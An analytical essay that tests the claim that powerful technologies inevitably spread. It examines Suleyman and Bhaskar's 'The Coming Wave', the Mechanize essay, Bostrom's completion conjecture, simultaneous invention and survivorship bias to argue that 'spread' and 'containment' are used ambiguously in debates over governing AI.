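# How to test the claim that powerful technologies inevitably spread

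## The claim and the argument built on it

Technological inevitability is the idea that new technologies arrive and spread more or less regardless of what people decide. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it usually takes the narrower form that powerful technologies have always spread from their first holders to everyone else, and that AI will too. Some writers go further and conclude that attempts to limit the development or spread of advanced AI will fail or are not worth making, a view called containment scepticism. People often assert the two views together, and they sometimes offer evidence for the first as if it settled the second.

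The best-known recent version of the claim comes from *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, and the writer Michael Bhaskar. They wrote that almost every foundational technology, from pickaxes and pottery to phones and planes, follows "a single, seemingly immutable law: it gets cheaper and easier to use", and eventually proliferates. Suleyman has since put the claim more strongly. In *Containment for AI* (2024), he dropped the word "almost" and called it inevitable that AI would spread as the hand axe and the printing press had. He told an interviewer for Roland Berger's *AI and society* that "the whole historical drift of technology is that it has never been contained".

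### Suleyman's waves

Suleyman and Bhaskar describe history as a series of waves. They define a wave as the worldwide spread of a generation of technology centred on a new general-purpose technology. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and comes to be used across the economy. Drawing on an earlier study, they count 24 such technologies in human history, according to extracts on Principus' page *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*. Seven appeared in the ten thousand years up to 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years. They expect AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) to be at the core of the coming wave. Brad Worley, who reviewed the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Coming Wave*, counts 24 earlier technologies and a 25th in progress.

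On this account, each of the 24 technologies spread widely for much the same reason. People want the thing, makers compete to supply it, the price drops, and then more people want it. To show how far prices fell, Suleyman and Bhaskar cite the economist William Nordhaus, who calculated that the labour needed to produce 54 minutes of good light in the eighteenth century now produces more than fifty years of it. Suleyman's 2024 essay adds the printing press and the internal combustion engine. Europe went from a single press in Mainz in the 1440s to around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after inventing his first, and the world now has over two billion engines, including those in lawnmowers.

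These are all cases of spreading, but the figures measure different things. The figure for light is a price, the one for presses is the number of machines printers had on one continent, and the one for engines is the number of units of every size after more than a century. None of them measures how soon a rival state or a criminal could get hold of the best version.

Suleyman and Bhaskar write that general-purpose technologies "become waves when they diffuse widely". By this definition, a technology that stayed with a handful of owners would never have counted as a wave, so "every wave has spread" is true whatever happened in history.

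### Containment, impossible and necessary

Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book's third chapter, defines containment as the power to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in the laboratory or already in use. In some circumstances, this includes stopping a technology from proliferating. The definition therefore ranges from limiting a technology, as driving licences do, to closing one down entirely, which is very hard.

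Suleyman usually means containment in the milder sense. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, another excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2023) tells readers to think of guardrails rather than a magic box that seals a technology away. In the 2024 essay he writes that containment seeks "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled".

The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and its thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". The first chapter ends by asserting both in consecutive sentences. In *AI's Wave*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book is devoted to the "not possible" thesis. The book then proposes a ten-step programme that includes safety engineering, audits, export controls to buy time, government licensing and treaties. Worley judged most, if not all, of the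 ten steps largely unattainable because of the bureaucracy and the cost.

Suleyman admits that the book may feel contradictory and says this is the honest position. The "must" expresses how bad he thinks the alternative would be. It is not a forecast, and needing something badly is no evidence that we can have it.

On a more charitable reading, "containment" means different things in the two chapter titles. Suleyman and Bhaskar say that past successes, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out substances that damage the ozone layer, were "not containment proper", because none stopped a whole wave of general-purpose technology. If the first title refers to containment proper and the second to licensing, auditing and slowing down, both can be true. But then the first title is no objection to those measures, which are most of what anyone proposes.

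In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman said that the safety of today's aircraft is a case of successful containment, which licensing made possible. He also lists planes among the technologies that follow the law of spread, so in his usage a technology can spread everywhere and still count as contained.

On nuclear weapons his position shifts in the opposite direction. In the book he and Bhaskar write that nuclear technology "remained contained" because of a deliberate policy of non-proliferation (stopping a capability from reaching further holders). In the 2024 essay he writes that nuclear weapons have never been truly contained, citing the thousands of deployed warheads, more states that want their own, and a long record of accidents and close calls. "Contained" means in the book that few states have the weapons, but in the essay it means something closer to the weapons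 endangering nobody.

### The Mechanize essay

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published in October, makes a blunter claim of inevitability. It was written for Mechanize, a company whose declared aim is to fully automate the economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, by banning one technology or promoting another, but these "will only delay the inevitable". They base this mainly on inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, and on similarities between civilisations that had no contact with each other.

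Barnett and colleagues forecast from this that AI that replaces human workers will win in the long run over AI that only assists them. They therefore think it is a mistake to hope, as some people do, that companies will build AI that assists workers and stop short of AI that replaces them. Their example is cleaning a room. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots that do the whole job can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They also argue that a country that refuses such AI will fall far behind the rest.

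The essay is more careful in the middle than at either end. Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but answer that coal, gas and hydroelectricity could replace it. They also accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They are left with the claim that when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", efforts to prevent its development will fail, although "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". This is much weaker than the image of the stream and the valley. Someone who wants to regulate AI, or to slow it by ten years, could accept it without changing their position.

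Barnett and colleagues predict that somebody will build the technology, whereas Suleyman predicts that nearly everybody will end up with it. If two companies owned every automated worker in the world and rented them out on their own terms, Barnett and colleagues would be right about full automation. Suleyman, who told Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023) that with steam and electricity "everybody has got access", would be right only if renting counts as access.

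### The argument in steps

Neither the book nor the essay contains the sceptic's argument in full. Put together from the pieces, it looks like this:

1. Powerful technologies have always spread.
2. Advanced AI is a powerful technology.
3. So advanced AI will spread.
4. So trying to contain advanced AI is futile.

Suleyman accepts the first three steps, though he sometimes adds "almost", and rejects the fourth. Barnett and colleagues use a different argument to reach a conclusion similar to the fourth step about attempts to prevent development.

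One can dispute the word "always" and the inference from what has happened to what will. Even if "always" is accurate, the argument can still fail through equivocation, the error of using a word with different meanings at different steps of an argument. Suppose a doctor tells Ana to stop drinking. One could then argue that having a glass of water is drinking, so the doctor has told Ana to stop having water. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "drinking" means drinking alcohol in the first and swallowing any liquid in the second. The error is easy to spot here because the conclusion is absurd, but it is much harder to notice when the listener already half believes the conclusion.

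Replacing "spread" with its full meaning each time it occurs shows whether that meaning changes during the argument. For the light, the presses and the engines to support step 1, it has to mean that over some decades or centuries, powerful technologies became cheap and large numbers of people came to use them or their products. With the same meaning, step 3 says that over some decades, AI will become cheap and large numbers of people will use it or its products. The argument holds up to this point, but step 4 no longer follows. A government can agree that most people will use AI and still license the largest AI developers, or keep a model that can design pathogens away from the public.

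To reach step 4, the sceptic has to take step 3 to mean roughly that the dangerous abilities of the most advanced AI will reach people who intend harm, soon enough to matter, despite serious efforts to prevent it. That would be a reason to doubt containment. But step 1 then has to have the same meaning, so we would need a history in which dangerous abilities always reached people who intended harm, quickly and despite serious opposition, and the spread of cheap light is not an example of that.

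The meaning of "access" shifts in the same way. Suleyman says that everybody got access to steam. But in their summary of *The Coming Wave* for the Next Big Idea Club, he and Bhaskar write that in earlier eras most powerful technologies belonged to "a small capital-rich elite or national governments". Their examples are a steam-powered factory, an aircraft carrier and a nuclear power plant. Both statements can be true, because millions of people bought cloth from steam-powered mills but very few owned one.

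The summary also has a consequence that it doesn't spell out. According to the summary, the new wave will be different because this time the leading technologies themselves will be within everyone's reach. If so, the prediction that everyone will hold powerful AI is a prediction that AI will break the historical pattern. It has to rest on facts about AI, such as falling costs and the ease of copying software, rather than on the 24 earlier cases.

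"Futile" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an effort will not stop a technology forever, or that it will achieve nothing worthwhile. Barnett and colleagues argue that such efforts are futile in the first sense, but concede that they can delay a technology. A levee that holds for two days before the river comes over it is futile in the first sense, but not in the second if the town used those two days to evacuate.

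### Four blanks to fill in

Most of these slips disappear once the person making a claim about spreading specifies what spreads, to whom, by when, and under what efforts to stop it. If the speaker leaves one of these out, the listener will silently assume an answer, usually the one that makes the claim most alarming or most comforting.

Two of Suleyman's statements can serve as test cases. In the 2024 essay, he wrote that AI "will be everywhere". In 2023, he told Marketplace that only 20 organisations could then train really powerful AI models, and that it was "likely or even inevitable" that 200 million people would be able to within a decade. The table states each claim as a containment sceptic might.

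| | AI will be everywhere | 200 million people will be able to train the most powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads | Use of AI products for ordinary tasks at work and at home | The ability to train a model as good as the best of its day |
| To whom | Most people and firms with an internet connection | 200 million people |
| By when | The mid-2030s | 2033 |
| Under what efforts to stop it | Ordinary regulation, with no serious attempt to keep the public from using AI | Any efforts at all, licensing and export controls included |

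The first sentence is defensible when its blanks are filled like this. Like the cases Suleyman cites, it involves a useful product, a broad public, a span of years, and no determined opposition. A writer for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, treats AI as already widely used.

The second is not defensible, at least on the evidence Suleyman gives, which is the falling cost of computing. His own figures are evidence against it. In the 2024 essay he writes that the computation used to train large models had grown a billionfold in a decade. Moore's law, as he describes it, doubles computing power every two years, which is a 32-fold increase in a decade. If the price of a calculation fell 32-fold while the largest training runs came to use a billion times as many calculations, the cost of the largest run rose about 30-million-fold, though from almost nothing. This is a rough estimate,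 and it doesn't prove that the best models will always be expensive to train. But it does mean that cheaper computing alone had not been bringing the frontier, the level of the best systems at a given date, closer to ordinary buyers.

A fixed level of ability, by contrast, may become easier to reach. Suleyman and Bhaskar report that Suleyman's later company, Inflection AI, could match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, with a system one twenty-fifth the size. By 2033, a great many people may be able to train a model as good as the best of 2023. In the Marketplace interview, "these models" could mean either.

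The last blank is the one people most often leave empty, and it matters most to a sceptic. The spread of a technology that few people minded is little evidence of what happens when people try hard to stop one. Suleyman and Bhaskar cite cases of resistance, such as the Ottoman attempt to ban the printing press, but one empire's ban is weak evidence about a joint effort by every state able to make the technology.

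The claim in the second column, if true, would defeat most containment proposals, while the claim in the first is compatible with nearly all of them. A sceptic who argues for the second claim and retreats to the first when challenged has not defended anything that bears on the dispute over containment.

### Opposite advice from the same claim

People who agree that AI will spread disagree about what to do. Barnett and colleagues, whose essay ends with a notice that Mechanize is hiring software engineers, want to speed up full automation because they think it is coming and will bring enormous wealth and medical cures. The Hoover writer leans towards adapting, arguing that AI is here and that its meaning will come from the uses people design for it. Suleyman wants to try harder to contain AI. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, he accepts that "some measure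 of anti-proliferation is necessary" and that this means real censorship, possibly across borders. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose strategy paper the Center for AI Safety promotes, also want non-proliferation, together with a threat to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance.

So the advice must rest on a further premise. For Barnett and colleagues, it is that the automated world will be good. The blogger keller, who is sympathetic to technological determinism, points out in *Water Above the Ocean* that their essay supports this premise with a paragraph and a half of possibilities, without arguing for them. For Suleyman, it is that uncontrolled spread could end in catastrophe. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects the starting point they share and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

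Suleyman, who wants to contain the technology, and Barnett and colleagues, who want to hurry it, both allow that delay may be possible. Suleyman writes, in a line that Issues in Science and Technology quotes, that people can slow the wave "at least for some period of time", though only in some areas. They disagree about the value of delay. Suleyman thinks it would give regulators and defences time to catch up, and by September 2026 some of the companies in the race were asking for that time themselves, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Barnett and colleagues object that people would go without the cures in the meantime.

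## Deciding what "inevitable", "always" and "beyond control" mean

Barnett and colleagues call full automation inevitable but allow that people might delay it. Suleyman calls the spread of AI inevitable but proposes ten steps for containing it. Whether either position is consistent depends on what "inevitable" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

### Four readings of "inevitable"

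| Reading | Everyday example | What would show the claim to be false |
|---|---|---|
| True by definition | The winner of a race finishes first | Nothing could |
| A tendency | People who take up smoking young usually still smoke years later | Many exceptions, though a few do it no harm |
| A forecast that holds unless someone acts | The bath is going to overflow | Nobody touches the tap and the bath doesn't overflow |
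| An outcome that follows whatever anyone does | The sun will set this evening | A single case in which people prevented it |

A claim that something is inevitable is a reason to give up only if nobody can prevent it, as with the sunset. If people can still prevent it, as when a bath will overflow unless someone turns off the tap, the claim is a reason to act quickly.

Writers seldom say which meaning they intend, but readers can usually infer it from their advice. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticizes the US senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as a force that acts on society from outside. But Sanders, who fears that AI could destroy perhaps 100 million jobs in ten years, also calls for a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the wealthy to reduce the harm. He treats the arrival of AI as settled and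 its effects as what will happen unless someone acts. Judging by his advice, Suleyman can't mean that AI will spread without limit whatever anyone does, even though he writes of an immutable law.

A writer's response to a counterexample also helps show what they mean. A tendency can have exceptions, but someone who claims that a technology will spread regardless of what people do has to explain the counterexample away or narrow the claim. Barnett and colleagues narrowed theirs when they discussed nuclear power and human cloning. If a writer replies that any technology people held back wasn't powerful, the claim becomes true by definition.

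### Why general-purpose technologies "always" spread

Testing whether technologies "always" spread requires knowing which technologies the claim covers. Suleyman and Bhaskar make it about general-purpose technologies. Economists invented that category, and they put a technology in it partly because it has come into wide use.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" (GPT) in a paper circulated in 1992 and published in a journal in 1995. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau restate its first criterion, pervasiveness, as "The GPT should spread to most sectors". The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), a US government reference work, uses the term for technologies that are "widely used", can keep improving, and make innovation possible in the sectors that apply them.

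Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give two definitions of a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The narrower requires that it "has many uses across most of the economy". The broader, which they prefer, requires that it "is widely used across most of the economy", and so includes technologies with a single generic purpose, such as the printing press, the three-masted sailing ship, the railway, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane. Both also require that the technology keeps growing in efficiency and range of use, and that it enables a cascade of further inventions in other sectors.

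Bekar and colleagues use "has many uses" to mean that a technology already has them, which excludes technologies that never caught on. They write that hydrogen fuel cells have many of the features that could make a technology general-purpose, but that nobody has yet made them efficient enough to become pervasive. They also write that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was one by 1990. So knowing that all general-purpose technologies spread would not have helped an economist in 1950 predict whether computers would.

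Bekar and colleagues identify a similar problem with defining general-purpose technologies by their large effect on the whole economy, as some economists do. Nobody could then ask whether such technologies always have large effects, because the definition would exclude the ones that don't. Their example is the laser, which meets all their criteria but caused no great upheaval because it fitted into the existing economy. The same objection applies to their own definition, which requires wide use. That requirement does no harm in a theory of economic growth, but it is a problem if someone uses the category to predict which new technologies will spread.

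"General-purpose technologies always spread" is a claim about the world only if one picks the candidates before knowing whether they spread. One would list technologies that at some date were improving quickly and seemed to have many possible uses, then count how many came into wide use. The list would be difficult to draw up, because Bekar and colleagues say that observers recognised the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early, while the rise of computers and the internet came as a surprise.

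A defender could reply that AI is already widely used and so belongs in the category. That may well be right, but we know that AI products have spread because we can see them, and the category adds nothing to that evidence. It also doesn't help predict whether any particular later system will spread. Bekar and colleagues stress that a general-purpose technology is a changing body of knowledge, and that a computer in 1945 was very different from one in 1950 or 1955. Computers as a class can spread even if some kinds of computer do not.

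### Inventing the same thing at the same time

If the definitions can't support inevitability, the claim needs evidence. Barnett and colleagues rely most on simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain built jet engines independently in the 1930s. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

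*Progression of the Inevitable*, a 2009 blog post by the writer Kevin Kelly, gathers much more of this evidence. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. The psychologist Dean Simonton merged their list with several others to get 1,546 cases, and counted how many had two finders, how many three, and so on. The counts fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent chance events produce. Kelly infers that who finds what is largely luck, and that individual inventors are replaceable.

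That is a fair inference about inventors, but the Poisson distribution also allows for inventions that nobody makes. Suppose the number of people who hit on a given invention in some period follows this distribution, with an average of *m*. The chance that nobody hits on it is then *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>. If *m* is 3, that chance is about 5%. If people who want to restrain the technology cut the number of attempts by three quarters, *m* falls to 0.75 and the chance rises to about 47%. These numbers are only an illustration, and *m* rises again over a longer period. But in this model, effort strongly affects when an invention arrives, so it is much safer to claim that an invention will arrive eventually than that it will arrive by a particular date.

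We also can't use Simonton's cases to estimate how common simultaneous invention is, because his lists include only parallel discoveries. Kelly answers this worry with the sociologist Robert Merton's view that every discovery with a single finder is a multiple discovery about to happen. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's similar claim that single discoveries are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". This may be true, but it's close to saying that the exceptions would have fitted the pattern if we had waited.

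Surveys are better evidence because they sample scientists instead of collecting known cases of simultaneous discovery. According to Kelly, Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists in 1974 whether anyone had anticipated their work. Of these, 46% said once or twice, and another 16% said three times or more. Jerry Gaston got similar answers from 203 British physicists. Being beaten to a result is clearly a normal part of a scientific career. But a scientist who published fifty results and was beaten to one of them counts as anticipated, so the share of discoveries with several finders could be far lower than the 62% of scientists who reported being anticipated.

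All of this evidence is about invention. It shows that one inventor's refusal rarely matters, because someone else is usually close to inventing the same thing. In most of these cases, though, nobody was trying to prevent the invention.

The same cases are much weaker evidence about adoption. Kelly's most striking case is the four-factor formula, which engineers need to calculate the critical mass for a nuclear chain reaction. Six teams derived it independently in the years around the Second World War, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. Four teams mostly ignored it as theory. Two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable but the form it took was not, and that the particulars often matter more to us.

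Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4 as an example of timing. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation for gaps this short in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said a breakthrough in AI can't come before computing is cheap enough, and is unlikely to come much after, because by then any PhD student can run the experiment. This gives a period rather than a date, and how soon the period ends depends on how many people can get access to the computing power.

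### Societies that never met

Hall and Héroult worked in different countries but drew on the same chemistry, so their shared background may explain why they converged. Barnett and colleagues therefore turn to societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids, currency, woven cotton, monumental stone buildings, and a monarch with a bureaucracy and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

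Drago replies that Mesoamericans knew about wheels and put them on children's toys, but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built raised, paved roads up to sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago objects that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas, which they loaded with packs. He adds that the Greeks had a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

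Barnett and colleagues could answer that a wheelbarrow isn't much of an advantage, and that people in Mexico City now drive cars. With the first answer, they would give up the claim that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same way, and keep only the narrower claim about overwhelming advantages. The second is open to Drago's objection that diffusion is not invention. Europeans brought wheeled transport to Mexico, so its use there today isn't evidence that the Aztecs would have developed it on their own.

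The comparison also fits poorly with the narrower claim. The Aztecs had nothing like the three-masted sailing ship, which Bekar and colleagues count as a general-purpose technology and which gave Europeans an enormous military and commercial advantage. Convergence between isolated societies is decent evidence that people tend to invent certain broad things, such as farming and writing, over thousands of years, but it is poor evidence about timing and mixed evidence about adoption.

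### Competition between societies

Dafoe's own argument is about adoption. An old saying holds that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone through it. Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the first comes under pressure and eventually either adopts it too or loses out. Over centuries, the ways of life that survive are the ones that compete well, whether or not people like them.

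Dafoe's main example is Japan. On his account, the Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade, and after some fifteen years of upheaval Japan set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe says Japan had a real choice, but only as long as the West left it alone. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan could hold out so long only because it was an island.

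Most states rely on technology invented abroad. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition between states makes leaders fear attack or coercion, and so makes them more willing to pass policies that speed up adoption of that technology.

This is the best argument for inevitability because it explains why a technology might spread even among people who would rather do without it. But it only works if some rival adopts the technology, gains by it, and can put pressure on the rest. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in modern times and that this can weaken the effect, though he thinks the effect persists.

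"Whatever anyone does" can mean whatever any one country does alone or whatever all countries do together. When the front rows of a stadium stand up, no single spectator behind them can get the view back by sitting down, but everyone could see if they all sat down. Similarly, competition prevents a country from holding back a useful technology by refusing it alone. All the countries able to build the technology might still be able to hold it back together, although competition helps explain why they seldom try.

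Like the Ottoman ban on the press, the failed controls that Barnett and colleagues list were efforts by a few governments at most, and people elsewhere were free to carry on. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

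Dafoe thinks much of the disagreement among scholars comes from the scale at which they study technology. Those who study single inventions see people making choices, while those who study centuries see something like determinism. He compares them to scientists who study ripples and scientists who study tides, both of whom are right. Most AI policy concerns years or decades, so evidence about centuries doesn't settle much.

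### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The most careful statement of inevitability is the Technological Completion Conjecture, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to this conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease.

The condition is about science and technology in general, so a ban on one line of research still leaves it met. Bostrom expects neglected capabilities to arrive anyway, either by an indirect route or once better instruments and understanding have made the direct route take very little effort. Someone could accept the conjecture and still think that a war or a collapse will end scientific and technological development before those capabilities arrive.

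Bostrom points out that the conjecture is not a tautology, because it could be false in two ways. Some possible technology might be so hard to develop that no amount of effort would succeed. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues, as would happen under a permanent and successful ban. Such a case would be hard to recognise in practice, because the conjecture has no deadline and its defenders could always say "not yet".

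Bostrom's conjecture is also only about whether someone, somewhere, obtains a capability. He writes that obtaining a capability doesn't imply that people will use it in any particular way, or at all. He allows that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on the laws in place when they do, and on chance. Barnett and colleagues claim much more, since they think the order is roughly fixed as well. Someone who wanted defences against engineered pathogens to arrive before the tools for making those pathogens could accept Bostrom's conjecture, but would have to reject Barnett and colleagues' claim about order.

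### Drago's other objections to Mechanize

Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of making their claim impossible to refute. If a technology arrives early, they can say that it offered no decisive advantage, and if people could develop one but don't, they can say that it wasn't decisively important. He has a point, because they judge nuclear power and cloning after the fact. They could answer him by defining an overwhelming advantage in advance. Their prediction that a country that refuses AI will fall far behind comes close to doing this, because it would be wrong if a large economy did without advanced AI for twenty years and kept up with its rivals.

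Drago's best example is renewable energy, which he uses to answer the argument that nuclear power was easy to restrain because it had substitutes. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, he points out, and governments and investors created one by paying for renewables until they could compete on cost. So whether a technology has a substitute is partly up to us. Solar power did catch on because it became cheap, as Barnett and colleagues' theory predicts, but it became cheap when it did partly because people chose to pay for it early. Drago hopes that AI tools that help workers will similarly become good enough to compete with systems that replace them, though he admits that he can't guarantee it.

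He also finds it odd that Mechanize is recruiting people to bring about full automation when it believes this is inevitable, and he compares the company to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. This objection is weaker. Barnett and colleagues say openly that we can only choose whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it. They think the outcome is fixed but the timing can change, so they can consistently work to make it happen sooner.

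### Spread and loss of control

"Beyond control" can mean that nobody steers a technology's overall course, that nobody can decide who gets it, or that nobody can make its use tolerably safe. People often infer the third from the first or second, but cars show that it doesn't follow.

Cars and aeroplanes are both general-purpose technologies on Bekar and colleagues' broader definition, so they have spread. Nobody planned how many cars there would be, and no government could now realistically keep them from the public. Yet governments test drivers, register vehicles, set standards for brakes and take away licences. They go further in aviation, where they certify aircraft designs, license pilots and mechanics, and can ground every plane of a given type after a crash. A technology can also be dangerous without spreading. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and Suleyman lists accidents and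 close calls involving them.

Control over cars came late. Dafoe points out that the seatbelt arrived decades after the car, although people could have invented it first, since it needs no engine. In 1965, about eighty years after Benz built his first car, Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the safety of American cars.

Other technologies may be much harder to control than cars. Cars are large, they come from a limited number of factories, and people drive them on public roads where the police can see them. Regulators could learn from crashes because each crash killed only a few people. Some people still drive drunk or without a licence, but the rules never had to work perfectly for the system to carry on. If a technology let one person kill thousands, it would not be enough for most people to obey the rules.

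## Checking which technologies the historical sample leaves out

Economists call a technology general-purpose partly because it came into wide use, so their lists can't include one that stayed rare. Looser lists of great inventions have a similar gap, even when they use no formal definition. Readers know Suleyman and Bhaskar's pickaxes, phones and planes largely because they spread, and few could name a machine that engineers designed in 1955 but nobody used.

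Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from a sample that contains mostly the cases that succeeded. Someone who admires the old houses on a street may decide that builders used to do better work, without considering that the badly built houses fell down long ago. Similarly, someone who has heard only of technologies that spread will believe that technologies always spread, whether or not they do.

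### Why failures leave little evidence

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the communication scholar Everett Rogers (1983) described this problem in his own field, which studies how new products and practices spread. He counted 3,085 publications in the field, and most of the research had what he called a pro-innovation bias. Researchers implied that everyone in a community should adopt the innovation, preferably soon, and that nobody should reject or alter it.

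Some of the bias arose because agencies that promote an innovation often pay for the research on it. Some came from the field's early history. One of its founding studies was about hybrid corn, which was profitable for every Iowa farmer in the study, and most later innovations were not nearly as good. But Rogers also gave a reason that would apply even to neutral researchers with no sponsors. People who adopt something leave a record of who took it up and when, while people who reject it leave very little. A researcher can ask farmers what year they first planted hybrid corn, but would struggle to find the farmers who once heard about some other seed and ignored it.

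So researchers knew more about fast spread than slow spread, and more about adoption than rejection. They also neglected campaigns to stop harmful innovations, such as cigarettes and other drugs, from spreading. This is the most serious gap for studying containment, because those campaigns are the closest thing to it in the field.

Rogers suggested following an innovation while it is still spreading, and comparing each success with a failure in the same community. He had tried the first method, but the agency promoting the innovation read his early results and changed its campaign, so his study altered the process he was studying.

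Rogers was writing mostly about farmers, villagers and health departments, so we can't use his evidence to estimate how often states give up weapons. But his point about records should apply to weapons too, and may be stronger there, because governments keep many of their abandoned projects secret.

### A worked example

Suppose engineers come up with 200 promising technologies over some period, of which 120 spread and 80 do not. Historians cover 95% of the ones that spread, because people still use or remember them, but only 20% of the 80 that do not.

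| | Spread | Did not spread | Share that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the technologies | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Those that historians write about | 114 | 16 | 88% |

Every case in the history books is accurate, but a reader who counts them will find that 114 of 130 technologies spread, or 88%, when the true figure is 60%.

The size of the error depends on how much more likely historians are to write about a success than a failure. Here they are 4.75 times as likely (95% divided by 20%). The odds of success in the books are 114 to 16, or about 7 to 1, and dividing them by 4.75 gives the true odds of 1.5 to 1. At the same rates of coverage, about half the technologies in the books would be successes even if only 35 of the 200 had spread.

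These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so survivorship bias doesn't show that few technologies spread. But a long list of successes is still weak evidence that powerful technologies inevitably spread, because historians would have produced one whether or not most technologies did.

### The rule against choosing cases by their outcome

To avoid this error, political scientists learn never to choose cases because of how they turned out. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested what happens when scholars break this rule. Many had studied the same fast-growing economies, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers and unions, and the scholars concluded that suppressing labour helps poor countries grow.

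Geddes gave developing countries a score from 1, for free unions and frequent legal strikes, to 4, for banned or wholly controlled unions or severe violence against workers. She compared the scores with economic growth between 1960 and 1982. In seven East Asian countries, the scores accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. In the larger sample, they accounted for 7%, and higher scores went with slightly slower growth. Governments in slow-growing countries had suppressed labour just as often, but few people had written books about those countries' growth. Geddes added that such a simple test can't prove the theory false.

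The same objection applies to Suleyman and Bhaskar's explanation that technologies spread because demand and falling prices reinforce each other. This may well describe all their cases, but testing whether demand and falling prices are enough to make a technology spread requires looking for technologies that had both and then stalled. Studying only the 24 successes could at most explain why some spread faster than others.

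### Technologies that people held back

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, covers some of the missing cases. Most involve technological restraint, which Maas defines as a decision to delay, abandon or not deploy a technology that people could have pursued. He also includes long delays that nobody decided on. These are some of his cases, with the reasons he gives.

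| Technology | Reason for the delay or abandonment |
|---|---|
| Flying shuttle for weaving | Weavers missed the idea for about five thousand years, until 1733 |
| Mechanised sawmills in England | Inventors and investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them |
| Electric cars in the United States | Buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring |
| Weather control as a weapon | Treaties ended the programmes of the Vietnam War era |
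| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Cost and concern about the risks |
| French hovertrains | Conflicts of interest within the state elite |
| "Machines that think" | The US defence research agency DARPA moved the money to more practical computing in the early 1990s |

He lists many more, including Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

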